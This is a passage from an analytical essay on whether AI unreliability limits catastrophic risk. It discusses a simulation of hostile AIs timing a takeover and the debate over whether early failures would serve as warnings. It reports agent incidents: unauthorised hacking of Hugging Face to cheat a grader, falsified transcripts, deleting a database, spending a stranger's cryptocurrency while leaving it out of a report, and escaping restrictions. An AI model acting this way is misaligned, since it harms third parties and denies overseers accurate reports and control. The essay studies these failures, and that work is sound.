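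Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Most organisations recovered within days because their staff could repair the machines by hand. Using models from several different companies would make a shared failure less likely, but perhaps not by much, because Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

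Random errors (variance) affect different copies of a model at different times, so the harm tends to stay local, whereas consistent errors (bias) affect every copy that meets the same situation. If AI failures are becoming more random, a simultaneous collapse is less likely, even as scattered accidents continue. The worst combination would be a model that is reliable enough for everyone to adopt but has one consistent flaw that no test has found.

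If an AI system has authority over something that can kill millions of people by itself, an error can cause a catastrophe without spreading or coinciding with other errors. Few things can kill that many people. Most industrial accidents, including the worst ones at chemical plants and dams, kill at most tens of thousands. The main exceptions are nuclear weapons and laboratories that work with potential pandemic viruses. For these, premise 3 is false, because one wrong decision could cause a catastrophe without the system having to get anything right. Governments and laboratories protect people by keeping such decisions away from AI systems, so in these cases the unreliability argument has to rely entirely on premise 2.

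## Whether early failures give warning in time

People are more likely to keep such decisions away from AI systems if they have seen the systems fail. Unreliability might therefore limit risk in a second way. If flawed systems fail early and visibly, people may have time to respond before better ones arrive. Writers on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a failure that falls short of catastrophe but alerts people to a danger in time to act.

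This version of the argument doesn't need premise 4. AI doesn't have to stay unreliable, as long as the unreliable systems come first and people learn from them.

### The most overconfident system acts first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), makes the most detailed case for expecting warnings. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video-game player famous for charging into a fight while his team was still planning it.) The blogger doubts that AI will soon be able to defeat humanity, but supposes for the sake of argument that many advanced systems secretly want to. Each system can only roughly estimate when it is ready, because it can't rehearse a takeover. It also can't wait forever, because people may discover its plans or another AI with different goals may act first.

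In the simulation, a thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for a good chance of winning, say 80%. The estimates average 10 years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so most systems are roughly right. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to 10.

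A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. If $n$ systems make independent errors, the first attack is most likely at roughly the time $t$ by which one system is expected to have acted:

$$n \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-10}{2}\right) = 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For a thousand systems, $t$ is 3.8 years. For ten it is 7.4 years, close to the 7.5 that titotal found.

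The first attack is adequately prepared only if no system underestimates the time it needs. The probability of this is $(1/2)^n$, which is about one in a thousand with ten systems and one in eight with three. The blogger judged from the simulation with three systems that the first attack had a decent chance of being on time and an equal chance of being at least four years early. By the formula, the chance of its being that early is lower, about one in fifteen.

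In another version, developers release new models over five years, during which the preparation a system actually needs falls from ten years to one and the estimates become more accurate. The median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early, because the worst forecasters were released first. The first attack stopped being premature only when the blogger spread the releases over 50 years, set the preparation time at 100 years for the first models and one year for the last, and kept the early errors small relative to the preparation time. Even the overconfident early systems then waited so long that a later, accurate one attacked first. When the first models needed 70 years of preparation instead of 100, the first attack was premature again.

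Warnings could come from accidents and criminal misuse as well as from hostile systems. A well-meaning system could send a smallpox sample to the wrong laboratory, and people with modest criminal aims would probably misuse AI successfully before anyone used it to conquer the world. titotal calls all of this speculation and asks readers not to treat the numbers as predictions.

Premature attacks are also dangerous in themselves. If 20 overconfident systems attack one after another and each has a 2% chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is 33%. Early failures therefore offer protection only if people respond after the first few.

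### If the systems share their mistakes

The simulation assumes that the thousand estimates are independent. In practice, thousands of agents may be copies of one model, and a flaw in its training would affect them all. In the table, each estimate still has a standard deviation of 2 years, but some of the variance comes from an error that all thousand systems share.

| Share of the variance that is common | Average time of first attack | Chance that it is not premature |
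|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.0 years | 14% |
| All | 10 years | 50% |

If a thousand AI systems are identical, they in effect make one estimate of what they need for an attack to succeed, and that estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If it is too high, the first attack people see is one the systems were ready for. If it is too low, all thousand attack too early on the same day. That would warn people, but it would do more damage than a single failed attack.

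Cooperation would weaken the argument further. If the systems could compare independent estimates and act on the average, the standard deviation of the estimate would fall from two years to about three weeks, and the most overconfident system would no longer decide the date. titotal expects systems with different training to cooperate badly, since even a rational one could not be sure that the others were rational. People would also have more chances to discover such a conspiracy. This reasoning is plausible for rivals from different companies but less so for copies of one model.

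### Failures that people explain away

Even a visible failure helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that they will. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could defeat. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system, and its weakness would give people an excuse to dismiss the warning.

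If a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping with a biological weapon, the developer might use the failure as a reason to speed up AI development. It might say that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to see through it, and that a more intelligent model would fix the problem. Or it might say that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Models had already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, but most people were not very concerned, partly because it happened rarely and in contrived conditions.

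Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their historical example. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. That possibility alone might have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but as of August 2025 such research continued with few restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. In their view, a shock helps only if somebody has a suitable response ready.

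Other precedents are more encouraging. titotal points out that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll, and that airport passengers were still taking off their shoes twenty years after the 2001 attacks. Nobody seriously disputed that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still uncertain. An AI failure may be more likely to change policy if its cause is as clear as Chernobyl's.

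The claim that superintelligence would give no warning also doesn't affect most of the simulation, because the simulation concerns systems that overestimate their own abilities. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, there might still be many failures on the way to it. But they doubt whether people would use those failures well.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition nothing terrible happened that time. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Similarly, some people take near misses in the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war nearly happened, and others as evidence that it was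 never going to.

An event should change someone's mind only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. People who think AI is dangerous and people who think it is harmless both expect a weak system to fail clumsily, so a clumsy failure does little to settle their disagreement. Gwern adds that organisations get used to small failures when nothing bad follows, and that many major accidents happen this way. titotal had considered a similar objection, that weak attacks would lull people into a false sense of security, and answered that a series of increasingly strong attacks could not.

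Aviation shows that people can learn from failures in time to prevent something worse. American regulators investigate every plane crash thoroughly and, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, have kept fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. But aircraft engineers understand the machines they repair, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

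### Agents that exceeded their instructions

AI agents have caused enough incidents since 2025 to allow a rough test of these arguments. The lesson from an incident depends on what went wrong. It is a failure of execution if the agent tried to do the right thing but did it badly, a failure of judgement if the agent should have stopped or asked, and a failure of goals if the agent pursued something its user did not want.

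In the mildest case, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database against instructions. The software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent in July 2025, and the database held his records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He did restore it, so the lasting harm was small. Deleting the data without asking was an error of judgement, and the false report about recovery was an error of execution. Replit then began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones, which is consistent with the argument that minor failures prompt fixes before serious ones occur.

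The attack on Hugging Face a year later was far more serious. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it gives its products. It intended the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

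Nobody was hurt, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

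The agents were trying to get a passing mark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to cheat to get the correct answers, but they believed the marking program would check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of those who attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. Many agents had therefore held acceptable answers for days and went on attacking another company for no benefit.

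That mistake matters for the unreliability argument because it prolonged the attack. The agents were wrong about something basic, but they were very capable at nearly everything they did as a result. Their goal was also at fault, since they were aiming for a good mark while OpenAI was trying to find out what they could do. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI likewise says it found no malicious intent, though an agent can do this kind of damage without any.

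The agents persuaded one another, so their errors of judgement were not independent, and having hundreds of agents did not provide hundreds of separate checks. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they realised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI recounts that one agent paused because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Some agents did refuse, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

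They also cooperated better than titotal expected of hostile systems, though not perfectly. Some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, while some ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other. Most were copies of one or two models, so this is only weak evidence about cooperation between rivals.

### The warnings before the warning

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents getting access to the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

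The people who handled the crash did not know what the other team had seen in May, or did not grasp its importance. They dealt with the outage and the exposed passwords. This fits Gwern's account closely, since each event looked like an ordinary technical problem until somebody connected them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

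The agents' clumsiness helped people notice them, since the crash came from the volume of their activity. They were also not hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale, and in the cases they saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the marking program. Human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so agents that wanted to deceive people could start from the methods these agents had developed, and their failures would be harder to see.

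OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had covered these tests. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour increased during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. This partly answers the complaint that developers never find out what went wrong. OpenAI found likely causes in the training, although it can't yet trace the behaviour to particular parts of the model.

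### Other companies and later incidents

Other developers had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during security tests that began in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured, so people share the blame. Because breaking into computers was the assigned task, the breaches look more like a failure to recognise, or to care, that the targets were real than like the result of a wrong goal. Axios reports that Meta made a similar admission.

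*OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, October 2026) describes incidents in which models hacked systems without being asked to. Models asked to look up public data broke into the live systems and took records that were not public. Another model ran out of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The sums and records may have been minor, but the users had asked for something harmless, and the models had the skill to get it by unauthorised means and lacked the judgement not to. Leaving the wallet out of the report is more worrying than spending the money, because early warning depends on people finding out about such failures.

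By the start of October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, about two thirds of the possible warnings did not reach the public.

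### Skill that grows faster than restraint

The incidents do not show whether newer models behave better or worse, because nobody knows how often the models had a chance to misbehave. A controlled comparison is more informative. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a simulation in which models could attack targets outside their assignment, though nobody asked them to. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

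The rate of completed attacks is the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{completed attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

The increase could come entirely from skill. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. It could also come from Astra being more willing to try. The two completion rates are consistent with either explanation, so they do not prove that judgement got worse.

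The results do show that any improvement in judgement was too small to make up for the gain in skill. A model that almost never attacked the wrong target would almost never succeed in such an attack, however skilled it became. If a model attacks the wrong target in a third of its runs, its incompetence is a safeguard, and each improvement in its abilities weakens that safeguard. The unreliability argument is most accurate in this case but also least reassuring, because developers are working to remove the weakness that provided the protection.

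The test used a simulation without the usual safeguards, so everyday use may be safer. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise the infrastructure around it, and found that ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A model's restraint therefore depends a good deal on how people set it up. This helps a company that controls its own product, but it helps less in tests and training runs, where the worst incidents happened.

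### How companies responded

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In response, it paused one kind of training for models it intended to release, postponed its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and safety. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their reasoning during all training and testing with tools. It is also training agents to stop or ask when a task is impossible, which directly addresses the lapse in judgement. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

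These pauses were short. OpenAI's lasted two weeks. The company restarted its postponed training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the attack.

In August OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. California alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as described by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. The company may not have classed the alert as severe. Detection was much faster than in the summer, when it took weeks, but OpenAI was still slow to act on the alert.

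OpenAI then announced a much wider pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools. On 28 September it emerged that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is some of the best evidence for premise 2 as a prediction about institutions, since a company under great commercial pressure held back a finished product because of the model's poor judgement.

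But holding back one version did not stop development. In November, Inc. Russia reported that the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether a possible delay was linked to the incidents. By December, Astra was ready for the UK's AI Security Institute to test.

### How governments responded

In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The federal government did not go that far, but on 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump vowed at about the same time never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press,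 and had said a few days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

American states were more forceful. Fifteen states demanded an account of the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In its lawsuit, California asks a court to order changes and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how the company tests models would matter much more.

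Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that all major developers have. Given what Anthropic and Meta disclosed, all major developers may well have the problem, but that is not reassuring.

Investigation is also improving, though it started out weak. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other research groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed beforehand,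 and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, restrictions that aviation investigators do not face.

So far, the warnings have changed how companies test their models more than how fast anyone builds them. The response has been faster than Yudkowsky and Soares expected but weaker than titotal hoped. In titotal's own story of a successful response, though, governments agree to stop after several waves of attacks and thousands of deaths, and nothing that agents did in 2025 or 2026 comes close to that.

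Whether a warning comes in time depends on how early the failure happens and how long the response takes. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks, while legislation and court cases usually take years. If the length of tasks that agents can handle keeps growing about tenfold a year, then by the time a two-year lawsuit ends, the agents in use will handle tasks about a hundred times as long as those the agents in the case could handle.

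## Whether the shortcomings will last

How much time people have to act on warnings depends on how long AI stays unreliable. Premise 4 of the unreliability argument is that the shortcoming will last. The protection that AI's errors offer is permanent if they come from something no developer can change, but if they come from the way companies currently train and test models, it lasts only until the companies find better methods.

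### Proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Some researchers argue that the errors can never disappear. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computer program that takes a question and returns an answer. It counts any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, and proves that for every such model there is a set of correct answers that it fails to match.

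The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for every possible model and a column for every possible question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
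| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Xu and colleagues choose the correct answer to question 1 so that it differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 so that it differs from model 2's, and so on through the list of models. Every model is then wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many mistakes.

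The proof holds for any design and any amount of training data. But its correct answers are chosen specifically to make the models fail, and it doesn't show that the questions people ask in practice are like that. The proof also applies to a pocket calculator, which people trust to do sums, because a calculator is a program too.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem does not cover a model that can look things up or use tools, and that it provides little information about probabilities. They still conclude that language models without outside aids, such as human control, cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but whether a system is safe enough depends on how often it errs, which the theorem does not establish.

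*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) explains why infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare. Suppose a model gets every question longer than 1,000 words wrong, of which there are infinitely many. If half the questions it is asked are longer than 50 words, a quarter longer than 100, an eighth longer than 150, and so on, only about one in a million is longer than 1,000 words. The paper proves that with enough good training data and a suitable method, a developer can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small.

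The theorem does not show that anyone could collect enough data. Even an error rate of one in a million would still mean a thousand errors a day for a system that answers a billion questions a day, and an attacker could look for the questions that cause them. These are good reasons to worry about accidents, but they give little reason to expect an AI system to fail at a long plan, because errors that rare would hardly affect it.

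### The limit on computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a language model cannot do a task correctly, except by luck, if the task needs more computation than the model performs. The number of operations a model performs to produce each token depends on the length of its input, not on the difficulty of the question. They measured one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and found that it always used about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whether it was asked to explain renewable energy or to solve an equation. They add that a second model often can't check the first one's work either, since checking may need just as many operations.

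According to their theorem, a model will unavoidably hallucinate on tasks whose difficulty grows at least as fast as the cube of their size. Multiplying two square matrices (grids of numbers) by the usual method is one such task. But growth rates matter only when problems are large. Multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices takes 8,000 multiplications, far fewer than the small model performs on even a short prompt, so a lack of operations would not explain a wrong answer.

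A model can also spread a calculation over many tokens, as a person does with pencil and paper. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each step has the same limit and models cannot write enough steps for many complex tasks. They cite research in which reasoning models failed at harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi. But later the same year, the voting system described earlier solved the puzzle with twenty disks. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model.

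An agent can also write a program and run it. For example, checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible by comparing it with every other route would mean going through about 60 quadrillion of them. A program using a standard method from the 1960s can do the check in roughly 400 million steps, which takes a laptop a few seconds. No known method can find the perfect answer to much larger problems of this kind, but people can usually manage without one. A delivery company only needs a short route, and an attacker doesn't need a perfect answer either.

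These proofs therefore support premise 4 only in a sense that doesn't matter much for catastrophic risk. An AI system, like a person, will never be right about everything, but it doesn't need to be in order to carry out a dangerous plan.

### Why models guess

A more useful approach is to ask why models make particular errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to the two main stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Developers then refine it into a useful assistant during post-training.

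Pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true and false statements and uses the model to sort them, accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Under reasonable conditions,

$$\text{rate of errors produced} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}.$$

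A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time. This holds when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Knowing Einstein's birthday, for example, doesn't help with anyone else's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a species she hasn't seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

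Unlike the diagonal proof, this result gives a rate. But it applies only to models that have just finished pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable in general. A program that answered only from a list of known answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, used an odd definition of error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counts any statement as a hallucination if it could not have come from the same source as the training text. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it made a discovery.

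Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with only a 5% chance of guessing correctly still scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The researchers compare the models to students who bluff in exams, though students also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing.

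Their remedy is to set a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

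Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores best. In the earlier example, one model gave 60 right answers and 36 wrong ones, while the other gave 45 right and 15 wrong. The first wins by 60 to 45 under the usual scoring, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts the second ahead by 30 to 24. If developers competed on tests with this penalty, they would have a reason to build models like the second.

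An agent could use the same rule to decide when to stop and ask. If wrongly deleting a database does 9,999 times as much harm as correctly deleting it does good, the agent should delete it only when more than 99.99% sure that doing so is correct. Kalai and colleagues think that matching penalties to real harms is impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the user and the task. A company training an agent for one job might find it easier.

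Better scoring would remove the reward for bluffing, but a model also has to predict when it is likely to be wrong. In the Princeton tests, agents were still poor at this. Better scoring would not solve the car-wash problem either, because a model that confidently overlooks the car has no reason to reply "I don't know". Still, hallucination results partly from a scoring rule that people chose and can change, so it is weak support for premise 4.

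### Tasks that a computer can check

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. For example, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so a developer can give a model millions of coding problems and score every attempt within minutes.

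Judgement is much harder to score. The result of a decision such as a military strike may come years later and depends partly on luck, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If one way of handling a negotiation succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, a developer would need to see about 1,600 negotiations handled each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A single run of each is enough to distinguish a program that always passes its tests from one that always fails them.

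Training on what a computer can check might even make judgement worse. If the score depends only on finishing the task, an agent that stops to ask whether it should continue scores lower than one that carries on. OpenAI found a similar problem after the Hugging Face attack. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

The opposing view is that developers can train judgement by using outcomes as the score. Forecasting is the clearest example. A model estimates the probability of an event, such as a government losing an election, and time shows whether the event happened. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$ and the model forecasts $p$, the average penalty is

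$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The penalty is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so the model does best by reporting its real uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of 0.30. Developers can use events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training text, so they don't have to wait for outcomes.

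Forecasting is only part of judgement, though. Judgement also includes making decisions, which change what happens next, while one model's prediction of an election usually doesn't affect the result. Almost no nuclear crises have ended in war, so a model also has few examples of that outcome to learn from.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives some evidence that judgement is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, it preferred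 Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time.

The company reported these results about its own models and used one of them as the judge. It also deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, so the figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. But a developer could use this method to score judgements after the fact, and a score that measures progress can often be used for training too.

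### AI research as a test case

AI research is a good test of AI systems' judgement, because it mixes tasks a computer can check with decisions it can't. It also matters more than most other work, because AI systems that could do the research themselves might quickly remove their remaining faults.

The models are already very strong at tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible without changing its results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. All of these figures come from Anthropic.

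In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the other kind of work. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two research papers that were not yet public, one question to each agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data a model receives has changed from the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

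The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first ideas, but gave up on the best ones too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dismissed them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time writing a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

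The agents also made poor use of good advice. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found and did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again with a new approach. GLM-5.1 similarly had the relevant information about its impossible tasks but did not act on it.

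The agents did show some of the error correction that long plans require. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their findings to make the papers look better.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge this bias. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw mostly the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest models for this kind of work.

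Some AI-written papers have passed blind review at conferences, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. An acceptance may therefore reflect a high pass@k, meaning that at least one of many attempts succeeded, rather than reliability.

The AI reviewers may matter more for premise 4 than the failed papers do. If an AI system can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use its verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning, and research judgement becomes more like a task a computer can check. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

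### What the companies report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

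OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Setting research questions requires judgement about what is worth studying, so OpenAI's plan assumes that AI will have this judgement in less than two years.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. In June, Anthropic had written that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. It thought these gaps might close, just as models had learned to explain jokes. It also said that more computing power and data might never give models the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would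 need a new idea.

Poor judgement would not necessarily keep AI research slow in the meantime. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

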